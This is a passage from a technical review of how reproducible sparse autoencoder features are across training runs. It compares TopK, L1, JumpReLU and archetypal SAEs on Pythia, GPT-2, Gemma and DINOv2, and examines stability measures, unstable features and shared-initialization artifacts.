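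Agreement also drops when more features can be active at once. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports an average matched cosine of 0.78 for TopK SAEs with 32 active features on Pythia-160M, and 0.68 with 128. Longer training raises agreement. The layer matters less. Paulo and Belrose found similar agreement across the middle layers of Pythia-160M and lower agreement in the earlier layers and the last one.

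These trends count against feature absorption as an explanation for the disagreement. In absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific feature fires instead. A feature for words that start with L, for example, may not fire on "lion" because a separate "lion" feature does. If different runs absorbed different words, their features would differ. The EleutherAI post favoured this explanation, partly because many unmatched features fire more often than features found in every run. The later paper argues that absorption isn't the main cause, because it gets worse with longer training and with fewer active features, yet both changes made the SAEs agree more.

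### The case for consistency as a standard measure

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up a model's activations, and that researchers shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses. Song and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting a PW-MCC of 0.82 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M and 0.79 for SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B. They want researchers who develop or share SAEs to report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They argue that even if a dictionary is only a useful division, it is more useful if it stays the same between runs, because other researchers build circuits and interventions from its features.

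Their theory concerns when a sparse description is unique. A dictionary $A$ satisfies the spark condition at sparsity $k$ if two different lists of strengths, each with at most $k$ nonzero entries, never produce the same activation. For three features in a plane, no two of them parallel, the condition holds at $k = 1$ because each feature produces only the points on its own line through the origin, and these lines meet only at the origin. It fails at $k = 2$ because any pair of the features can produce every point in the plane.

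Song and colleagues adapt a theorem from earlier work on dictionary learning. Suppose two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition and both reproduce a sufficiently varied set of activations exactly, with at most $k$ features for each. The dictionaries must then be identical apart from the order and scale of their features. A TopK SAE limits itself to $k$ features by construction. It also satisfies the spark condition if its encoder $E$ can recover every sparse list $f$ from the activation $Af$ that the list produces. To see why, suppose that two lists $f$ and $f'$ produce the same activation. Then

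$$f = E(Af) = E(Af') = f',$$

so the two lists were the same all along.

Real SAEs don't meet these conditions. They don't reconstruct activations exactly, and the theorem assumes a set of $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ activations, where $F$ is the number of features. For $F$ = 16,384 and $k$ = 20, this is about $10^{133}$, whereas Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. They accept that a high PW-MCC on a language model is evidence of approximate consistency, which the theorem does not guarantee.

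They tested the theory on the artificial data where the standard L1 autoencoder did no better than chance. Each activation was a sum of three of the 16 true features, with random strengths, in eight dimensions. Agreement between five TopK runs rose during training along with recovery of the true features, and both ended close to 1. For the L1 autoencoder, both scores peaked at about 0.72, then fell to 0.63. The test shows that TopK can find the true features when the autoencoder has the right number of features and the right $k$.

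A language model probably has far more features than any SAE can hold, so Song and colleagues also trained SAEs with 80 features on data generated from 800 true features. Agreement between runs was only 0.60. When they made some groups of true features more common than others, a disproportionate share of the SAE's dictionary went to the common groups. Rare features should therefore agree less between runs, and on Pythia-160M they did. Features that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average matched cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent features.

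Matched features with high cosines also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated, from 1 to 10, how closely the descriptions of the two features in a pair agreed. The average rating was 8.3 for 20 pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 for 20 pairs with a cosine below 0.11.

### How a mean of 0.80 fits with a shared fraction of 30%

Suppose a share $s$ of the matched pairs have a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The mean is as high as possible if these pairs are exact copies and all the others lie just below 0.7, so

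$$\text{mean} \leq s + 0.7(1 - s).$$

If the mean is 0.80, $s$ must therefore be at least one third. The shared fraction can be lower than one third under Paulo and Belrose's rule, because the rule also rejects pairs whose encoder rows differ.

Including the encoder in the comparison can greatly change the measured agreement. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and scored them in three ways. The mean maximum cosine was 0.48, and 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the strict rule.

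So a mean of 0.80 and a shared fraction of 30% could even describe the same pair of dictionaries. The two papers studied different dictionaries, however, and Song and colleagues' probably do agree more. In their results for Pythia-160M, 13,640 of 16,383 matched pairs have a cosine above 0.58. With an overall mean of 0.82, more than half of all the pairs must then be above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose report an average cosine of 0.72 for features whose encoder and decoder matchings agree, and 0.33 for the rest, so their overall average can't exceed 0.72. (Their average appears to include the encoder, which PW-MCC leaves out.)

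Several differences in design could explain the gap. Song and colleagues' dictionaries on Pythia-160M are half the size and use activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They also tried several settings for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, so their 0.82 is closer to the best score for this kind of SAE than to a typical one.

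### The dispute over TopK and L1

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller L1 dictionaries, had reported that over 90% of features were shared.

Song and colleagues' PW-MCC scores point the other way:

| SAE type | How it chooses active features | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
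|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | The $k$ strongest for each token | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | An average of $k$ per token across a batch | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | A separate on/off switch for each feature, with a sparsity penalty on the switches | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | A learned threshold for each feature | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard | ReLU with an L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The theoretical arguments are inconclusive. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK makes training harder because a tiny change in the weights can abruptly switch one feature off and another on. Song and colleagues argue that a fixed $k$ helps make the best dictionary unique. Both could be right, since training could get stuck before reaching the best dictionary, even if it is unique.

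Song and colleagues attribute the low score of the standard SAE partly to dead features, which almost never fire. A dead feature gets little or no training signal, so it can stay close to its random starting direction. Its best match in another run would then be near the chance level of about 0.15, and PW-MCC gives it the same weight as any other feature. How many dead features would this explanation need? Suppose the live features of the standard SAE agreed as well as TopK's average of 0.82. A share $q$ of dead features would then lower the score to

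$$0.82(1-q) + 0.15q.$$

Setting this equal to 0.47 gives $q$ = 0.52, so about half the dictionary would have to be dead. Dead features would also lower Paulo and Belrose's shared fraction, so they can account for the difference between the two papers only if Paulo and Belrose's L1 SAEs had far fewer dead features.

Leaving dead features out of the score can also mislead, because the shared percentage can rise when fewer features are live. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, an even smaller model. The strictly shared fraction of live features rose from under 2% to about 35%. With $k$ = 40, though, the penalty left only 1,699 of the 16,384 features alive. The number of shared features roughly doubled, from at most about 330 to about 600, while the percentage grew more than tenfold. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes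 from the smaller effective dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn similar ones.

The choice of settings may also have favoured TopK in Song and colleagues' comparison. On Pythia-160M, the standard SAE scored highest with the strongest L1 penalty they tried, and TopK with the smallest $k$, so either might have scored higher outside the range tested. JumpReLU scored 0.49 on one model and 0.74 on the other, so the ranking on one model may not generalize. A fairer test would train standard and TopK SAEs on the same activations, at matched sparsity and reconstruction error, and report agreement for the whole dictionary and for live features alone.

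### Good reconstruction without reproducible features

Reconstruction, which researchers often use to judge SAEs, can be good long before the features are reproducible. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares each agreement score with the score expected from random dictionaries. For SAEs trained with limited compute on stored activations, reconstruction appeared to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but scores on tests of the features' activations and function lagged behind.

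Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* tracks the same process in a small model trained on arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but agreement between TopK decoders kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at a mean maximum cosine of 0.73, or 2.44 times chance. On Pythia-410M, dictionaries of very different sizes all reached agreement of 4.3 to 4.7 times chance after enough training. Larger dictionaries may need longer to train, which could partly explain why they agree less in other experiments.

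High agreement early in training can also be misleading. Some training recipes replace dead features with new ones. Liu found that this raised agreement to 0.888 after 10 passes, but agreement then fell below that of SAEs trained without replacement.

The amount of data matters in a similar way. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with 5 million. Other functional tests, such as whether a single feature can identify a concept, showed no consistent benefit from more data. The share of features that strictly matched the reference, however, kept rising. The figures below are for Gemma-2-2B:

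| Activations used | Same partner from encoder and decoder, BatchTopK | Strictly shared, BatchTopK | Strictly shared, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

With 5 million activations, matching the BatchTopK SAE's features by encoder or by decoder usually gave the same partner in the reference, but the average decoder cosine was only 0.45. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a small SAE budget may be enough for functional tests, but that claims about individual features need an explicit reproducibility check.

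The last column supports the view that L1 SAEs agree more, but the SAEs being compared also differ in sparsity. The BatchTopK SAEs in the study average 80 or 160 active features, whereas one of the L1 SAEs on the same model has about 1,300.

It is also unclear whether the extra data or the extra training caused the rise. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each selected activation only once. These statements seem to conflict, because with batches of 2,048, one pass through 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps and one pass through 500 million takes about 244,000.

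To interpret the 29%, we would also need to know how well two SAEs trained on all 500 million activations agree. Paulo and Belrose's fully trained SAEs shared only 30% to 42% of their features, so 29% may already be close to the highest agreement we could expect.

The smaller runs and the reference may also have started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs of matched features from an L1 SAE, and in two of the pairs the feature has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). If the starting weights were independent, each dictionary's 16,384 or more features would give each of these matches in numbering a probability of at most 1 in 16,384. If the runs did start from the same weights, SAEs with different seeds would probably agree less than the table suggests.

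## Which features come back: 96 dictionaries from one GPT-2 layer

Comparing two dictionaries shows only whether each feature has a close match in the other run. Paulo and Belrose's nine runs suggested that some features recur much more reliably than others, but nine runs are too few to measure a single feature's recurrence rate precisely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each on a billion tokens, varying only the starting weights.

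### Reappearance probability

One of the 96 dictionaries serves as the anchor, and each of its features is a candidate to look for in the other 95. A feature reappears in another run if any feature there has a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with it. For an anchor feature with direction $e_i$, the reappearance probability is

$$p_i = \Pr\left(\max_j \cos(e_i, e_j^{(k)}) \geq 0.7\right),$$

where $e_j^{(k)}$ runs over the features of a new run $k$. If $X_i$ of $N$ other runs contain a match, then $X_i$ follows a binomial distribution, and the estimate and its standard error are

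$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{N}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{N}}.$$

Two anchor features can share a match under this rule, but one-to-one matching gave nearly the same set of matched features (a Jaccard index of 0.978).

For a feature with a true probability of 0.75, the standard error is 0.19 with five comparisons and 0.04 with 95. The extra runs matter most at the extremes. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its estimate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05, which with 95 comparisons means at least 91 matches or at most 4. Five comparisons can only give multiples of 0.2, so "stable" would require five matches out of five. A feature with a true probability of 0.75 would pass that test 24% of the time, and one with 0.9 would pass 59% of the time. With 95 comparisons, these chances drop to less than one in a million and about 3%, and a feature with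 a true probability of exactly 0.95 still passes only about half the time.

### Two peaks and a wide middle

The estimates have two peaks. Many features recur in nearly every run, and a smaller, separate group recurs in almost none. The mean is about 0.75, so a new run should contain a match for about three quarters of the anchor's features. (Paulo and Belrose's figures of 30% and 42% come from a stricter rule that also compares encoders.)

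In the main setting, 52% of features are stable and 10% are unstable. The other 38% fall between these two groups, and their average probability must be about 0.6 to produce the overall mean.

The shares depend strongly on the type of SAE. All the dictionaries below have 16,384 features and come from the same layer. Explained variance is the fraction of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures.

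| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary trained for several values of $k$) | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
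| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

These results support Paulo and Belrose in the dispute over TopK and L1. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, because L1 SAEs reconstruct worse than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. But reconstruction alone doesn't explain the difference in stability. The L1 SAE with 91 active features has almost the same explained variance as the TopK SAE with 32, yet about a ninth as many unstable features. JumpReLU matches the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable features.

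Song and colleagues suggest that dead features lowered their L1 scores. A dead feature still near its random starting direction would count as unstable, so at most 0.3% of the features in the first L1 row here could be such features.

The share of unstable features also depends on the layer. In TopK SAEs of the same size, it is 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3% at layer 10. Dictionary size has no consistent effect. Quadrupling it lowered the unstable share to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. For layer 7 of GPT-2, this comparison across layers gives 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable, while the table above gives 9.8% and 52.2% for what appear to be the same settings. Differences of a few points between rows may therefore mean little.

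### What the unstable features contribute

If unstable features contributed as much as stable ones, two dictionaries would explain the model's activations in substantially different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether they do by setting the strengths of chosen features to zero, decoding the rest, and measuring the explained variance. They then put the incomplete reconstruction into GPT-2 in place of the layer's real activation and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

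Stable features fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so removing equal numbers would remove more activity from the stable group. The experiment therefore removed either $N$ random stable features or $4N$ random unstable ones, with ten random draws for each $N$. The unstable group lost about 1.6 times as many activations as the stable group ($4 \times 0.18 = 0.72$, compared with 0.44). Even so, removing unstable features barely changed the explained variance and raised the prediction loss only modestly, while removing stable features worsened both measures much more.

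Some of the difference arises because stable features more often have very high average strengths when they fire, and removing a strong feature changes the reconstruction more. The result also describes a typical unstable feature, so a few unstable features could still matter a great deal.

Stable and unstable features respond to different kinds of text. Gerasimov and colleagues generated automatic explanations of the features and tested them on new passages, much as Paulo and Belrose did. Explanations of unstable features mostly concern spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". Explanations of stable features more often concern meaning or grammar, such as reflexive pronouns or the phrase "so as to". Among explanations that did reasonably well on the test, the word "substring" appears in 39% for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and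 32%. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy on a balanced set of 100.

### The same region, described with different directions

When a feature has no match in any other run, the other runs may have missed what it represents, or they may have covered the same part of activation space with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing the spaces that each run's unstable features span together.

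The method starts with the unstable features of run $a$ and finds the $r$ perpendicular directions that capture as much of their total squared length as possible (a singular value decomposition). Let $P_a$ be the projection onto these directions, and let the columns of $X_s$ be the unstable features of a different run $s$. The share of run $s$'s features that run $a$'s directions capture is

$$\frac{\|P_a X_s\|_F^2}{\|X_s\|_F^2}.$$

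Directions from one run captured another run's unstable features nearly as well as that run's own best directions did. If the two runs' unstable features were unrelated, the share captured would be about $r/768$.

A second test makes it less likely that this happens merely because all features, stable or not, favour the same parts of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify one dictionary's unstable features from their decoder directions, and it worked almost equally well on other dictionaries. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.7, whereas labelling every feature unstable would score about 0.2. Unstable features therefore occupy a recognisable region that is similar from run to run.

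The region is large, however. Its effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions that the features use substantially, is 450 to 500. That is 59% to 65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. A dictionary's roughly 1,600 unstable features could fill such a space in many different ways. By the formula for random directions given earlier, the best match between two random sets would have a cosine of only 0.17, so it is unsurprising that single features don't recur. The agreement between the regions is also less specific than the term "low-rank subspace" suggests, since even a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture 65% of the features' squared length.

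### A synthetic model with 20 features in a plane

To check that a shared subspace can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty point in generic directions, and the other 20 lie in the same two-dimensional subspace. Each activation is the sum of eight randomly chosen features.

TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly. The learned features corresponding to the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true features poorly, but the subspaces they spanned were more similar between runs than random subspaces. This result fits the uniqueness theory that Song and colleagues use, because 20 features in one plane violate the spark condition if two can be active together.

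But a free choice of directions within the plane can't fully explain the 0.25 figure. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 45 degrees, and 20 directions spread evenly around a circle are only 18 degrees apart. If every SAE had learned 20 directions spread around the plane, nearly all of them would have had a match. The low figure suggests that many of the learned features pointed partly out of the plane. In GPT-2, by contrast, the unstable features have hundreds of dimensions along which they can differ.

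The SAE's errors contained information about the true features in the plane. When only one unstable feature was active, adding its direction to the reconstruction error gave a vector close to one of the 20 true features. Clustering these vectors partly recovered the 20 features. The procedure requires knowing how many features to look for, and putting the recovered directions back into the SAE did not improve reconstruction after retraining.

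Gerasimov and colleagues present all of this as evidence for one possible mechanism. They state that it does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

Shared subspaces may arise because many concepts occupy more than one direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B's activations for concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle. Days of the week form a loop, and temperatures form a curve. These curved shapes are the "manifolds" of the title.

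An SAE can represent a curve only with straight directions. It can use a few features as coordinate axes for the whole shape, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, or give each part of the curve its own feature, which they call shattering. They call the mixed case dilution, where many features with overlapping ranges cover the curve together. The SAEs they trained on Llama mostly showed dilution. Goodfire, where much of the work took place, gives an example in its summary, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, in which one feature fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat.

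Different seeds can give different features under each option. Two runs could learn different axes for the same plane, or divide the temperature scale at different points, and still reconstruct the activations equally well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains the instability others had measured. They also found that features of one concept in the same dictionary often don't have similar decoder directions, but that grouping them by which features fire together works well. Matching features by decoder cosine may therefore miss that two runs have covered the same concept.

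A small test on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure, did not find the predicted subspaces. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) studied SAEs trained on this model. Five features had clear biological meanings that agreed with independent annotations or known sequence patterns. Four fired at zinc-binding sites, and one on a particular histidine (an amino acid) in a pattern found in many enzymes. All five were unstable, with average matched cosines between 0.21 and 0.41.

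For each of the five, Jedryszek and Crook found up to eight features per run that fired on the same parts of proteins, and measured how far the spans of these groups overlapped between runs. The overlap was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for single amino acid features under the same procedure and about 0.02 expected for random subspaces. So these features were informative and unstable, but didn't appear to share a small subspace across runs. This test covered only five features, and a different way of grouping them might have given another answer. The result is compatible with the GPT-2 findings, because a region of several hundred dimensions can recur even if the small groups within it do not.

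### Whether a match is the same feature

Shared subspaces could also mean that some features counted as stable are mismatched. Where a dictionary has many similar directions, a feature's match above 0.7 might be only a neighbour of its true counterpart.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested this on Pythia-70M in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They measured a feature's crowding as its average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They found that crowded features were more stable, although they had expected the opposite because a dense region seems to leave more freedom in choosing directions. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one is more crowded 82% of the time but fires more often only 61% of the time.

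The matches were mostly genuine. Across tokens, a stable feature's activation strength had a median correlation of 0.90 with that of its best match in another run, and a correlation near zero with that of its second-best match. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. These results are good evidence that stable features are more than arbitrary members of a shared subspace, but they do not cover the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues' account is meant to explain.

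Crowding is also practical to use because it requires only one run. A classifier that combined it with five other statistics from a single dictionary reached 0.87 on the same scale. After training on Pythia-70M, the classifier worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as classifiers trained on those models' own labels. The labels are rough because most come from three runs. A feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.75 would match in both other runs, and so count as stable, 56% of the time. When Lim and colleagues used five runs instead of three, crowding predicted stability better.

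Both experiments fed the data to every run in the same order, and a new order would probably lower their stability figures.

### More training and an untrained model

Longer training moves some of the middle group into the stable group but leaves most of the unstable features unstable. Ghosh and colleagues found agreement still rising at 50 million activations, which could mean that unstable features only need more training. But when Gerasimov and colleagues varied training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, compared with 9.8% at one billion tokens. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

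Gerasimov and colleagues also trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, and unstable features dominated over a wide range of cosine cut-offs. Many features of the untrained model still received high scores for their automatic explanations, so those scores didn't reveal the problem.

The scoring may be partly responsible. Gerasimov and colleagues say they chose 12 of the 14 test passages for each feature because the feature fires in them, so answering "yes" every time would be right in 86% of cases. But Heap, Lawson and colleagues found similar scores for trained and random Pythia models when they used a different test, on which features of pure noise scored near chance (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

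Gerasimov and colleagues, in their conference abstract, recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The results from the untrained GPT-2 support using it as a null check, since a dictionary with many stable features is unlikely to come from a model without learned structure. Using it as a filter is riskier. In the protein model, discarding every feature with an average matched cosine below 0.5 would have removed all four zinc features and the histidine feature.

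### Building one dictionary from many runs

A researcher with many runs can also select the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, dropping any feature that had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with one already in the pool. They estimated how likely each remaining feature was to reappear, used the 16,384 most likely as the starting dictionary of a new SAE, and trained it for another 2 million tokens.

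The new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features, and a modest number of source runs was enough to achieve this. An SAE built from the least probable features did worse than one started from random weights and trained for the same 2 million tokens. The new SAE's results on standard benchmarks were mixed. Its average explanation score rose from 0.82 to 0.85 and its score for detecting a concept with one feature rose from 0.66 to 0.67, but it did slightly worse on two tests of removing information by switching features off.

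Other ways of raising stability harm reconstruction more. For example, changing the training loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little reduced instability but made reconstruction much worse. Pooling avoids most of that harm but requires training several SAEs, and Gerasimov and colleagues note that it doesn't show that a single training run could do the same.

The extra training also undid some of the selection. Every chosen feature had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 beforehand, but some had lower probabilities afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions help with reconstruction. A stricter test of the method would be to build two dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compare them, because high reappearance in the source runs does not guarantee that the finished dictionaries agree.

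## Agreement produced by a shared starting point: archetypal autoencoders

Pooling features from many runs takes a lot of compute, so researchers have also tried to design SAEs whose runs agree without pooling. The best-known design is the archetypal SAE, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed for image models in *Archetypal SAE*. Its runs agreed much more closely than those of ordinary SAEs, but a later reanalysis attributed this to their shared starting point.

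### How an archetypal SAE works

An ordinary SAE can point a feature in any direction, including directions that have little to do with the data. Fel and colleagues suspected that this freedom lets different runs learn different features, so they restricted every feature to the convex hull of the activations. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. For three points in a plane, it is the triangle with those points as corners, including its interior.

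Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical. Fel and colleagues first summarise them with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar activations and returns the average of each group, called its centroid. If the rows of $C$ are the centroids, the dictionary is

$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

with one feature per row. Each row of $W$ holds the weights for one feature, and $\Lambda$ is a correction that lets features move slightly outside the hull, up to a limit $\delta$. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but leaves the centroids fixed.

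Fel and colleagues trained each method four times with different seeds and averaged the cosines of features paired by one-to-one matching. These are their results for dictionaries of 2,000 features on DINOv2, an image model from Meta:

| Method | Agreement between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Archetypal SAE with correction $\Lambda$ | 0.927 | 89.3% |
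| Convex NMF (an older method that also builds features from weighted averages of the data) | 0.933 | 55.5% |

The archetypal SAE seemed to combine the agreement of the older method with the reconstruction of a TopK SAE.

Fel and colleagues also prove a bound on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries can be. For $k$ features without the correction $\Lambda$, and two sets of activations $A$ and $A'$ that differ by at most $\varepsilon$,

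$$\|D - D'\|_F \leq \sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{k}\,\min(\|A\|_F, \|A'\|_F).$$

The bound does little to guarantee agreement between runs. When the data are identical, its first term disappears, but its second is so large that any two dictionaries in the hull satisfy the bound. Each feature is a weighted average of activations, so it can't be longer than the longest activation, whose length is at most $\|A\|_F$. Two sets of $k$ such features are therefore at most $2\sqrt{k}\,\|A\|_F$ apart.

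### Agreement without convergence

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, noticed that the archetypal runs all began with the same dictionary. The published code starts $W$ as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ at zero, so each feature starts at the centroid with the same index. The centroids are the same in every run, so the distance between any two dictionaries is exactly zero before training. The seed still changes the encoder's starting weights and the order of the data, but these affect the dictionary only through training. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison started from different random dictionaries.

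Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, which means that two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilization, which means that runs with different starting points become more alike during training. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the dictionary, because fixing every random choice would give perfect stability with any method, even one that learns nothing.

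Brzozowski and Chung varied the shared start and the convex hull separately to find out which produced the agreement. They used Fel and colleagues' public example, which trains SAEs on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits, and repeated the experiment on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. The distance below is one minus the average matched cosine, so lower values mean closer agreement.

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Variance explained, Pythia |
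|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, centroid start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Archetypal without the hull constraint, centroid start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |
| TopK, centroid start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The last two rows are identical because an archetypal SAE without its constraint is a TopK SAE that starts at the centroids. They count as one result. With the same start, an ordinary SAE agrees more closely across runs than the archetypal SAE and reconstructs better, so the constraint wasn't needed for agreement and, with a shared start, reduced it.

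To test stabilization directly, Brzozowski and Chung then kept the centroids but gave each archetypal run its own random $W$ and $\Lambda$. During training, they measured the average distance from each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run. This distance began at about 0.88, close to what random directions would give for 4,096 features in 768 dimensions. The archetypal runs did converge from different starts, but more slowly than ordinary TopK SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the distance had fallen to 0.35, compared with 0.17 for TopK.

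These experiments compare only two runs per condition, on one class of images and one layer of one language model, without a search over settings. Longer training could change the ranking. The random start may also handicap the archetypal SAE, because a random average of thousands of centroids lies close to the overall mean and keeps little of what distinguishes them. A fairer test would rerun k-means with a new seed or a new data sample, so that each run had different but sensible centroids. Brzozowski and Chung's ablations don't include this test.

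They also overstate a supporting argument, that $\delta$ keeps the final distance between runs small. $\delta$ limits only how far a feature can leave the hull, and a feature can still move a long way inside it as the weights in $W$ change. Their archetypal runs on DINOv2 started at a distance of zero and ended 0.243 apart.

Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Some of their evidence doesn't depend on agreement between runs, and Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the constraint has other benefits. In one test, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, each drawn from a set of 9 to 20, and gave each SAE as many features as there were objects in the set. For each object, they picked the feature and threshold that best predicted whether it was in the collage. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE with $\Lambda$ averaged 94.5% and the TopK SAE averaged 81.4%. Always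 answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK result is fairly weak.

K-means scored 76.8%, which suggests that the centroids by themselves don't explain the archetypal SAE's advantage. But the comparison doesn't include a TopK SAE that starts from the centroids, so it can't show whether the advantage came from the constraint or the starting point.

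### Shared starts in other comparisons

A shared starting point can make features agree across runs even when training changes them a lot. Suppose a feature starts in the same direction in two runs, and in each run its trained direction has a cosine of $c$ with that start. If the two changes are otherwise unrelated, the trained directions have a cosine of $c^2$ with each other. If the feature turns by 33 degrees in each run, $c$ is 0.84 and $c^2$ is about 0.71, which still passes the usual cut-off of 0.7 for a shared feature.

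The same effect could inflate matches between layers. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the layers of its Gemma 2 models. Researchers can follow a feature through such a collection by looking for similar decoder directions in the next layer. If one seed initialized all the SAEs, feature 500 started in the same direction at every layer with a dictionary of the same size, and some of the similarity between layers would come from the seed. Features that rarely fire would be most affected, since training moves them least.

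Feature numbers, such as those in the examples Ghosh and colleagues printed, provide a simple check for a shared starting point. If two runs start independently, one-to-one matching should pair only about one feature in the whole dictionary with a feature of the same number.

### A shared mean raises every cosine

Brzozowski and Chung found a second problem, in the cosine itself. The average activation $\mu$ of a model is usually some distance from the origin. Every centroid is the sum of $\mu$ and a difference that sets it apart from the others. Two centroids with unrelated differences still share $\mu$. If the differences have equal length $r$, the cosine between the centroids is

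$$m = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + r^2}.$$

The average cosine between centroids was 0.362 on Pythia-160M and 0.298 on DINOv2. It fell to 0.002 and −0.001, respectively, after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation.

How much this inflates an agreement score depends on how similar the features already are. If the differences have a cosine of $\rho$ with each other, the full cosine is

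$$m + (1-m)\rho.$$

With $m = 0.36$, unrelated features score 0.36 and features with $\rho = 0.53$ reach the cut-off of 0.7. The chance levels for random directions are therefore much too low for uncentered archetypal dictionaries. The inflation is small for close matches, since $\rho = 0.90$ becomes 0.94. If Fel and colleagues' 0.927 on DINOv2 contained the full effect of the mean, the corrected score would still be about 0.90. The shared starting point is a more serious problem than this inflation.

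The published score may not contain this effect. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized the activations, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which would remove the shared mean. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying software library, but the code behind the published results may have been different. Brzozowski and Chung's ablations above use centered activations, so the conclusion about the shared start holds either way.

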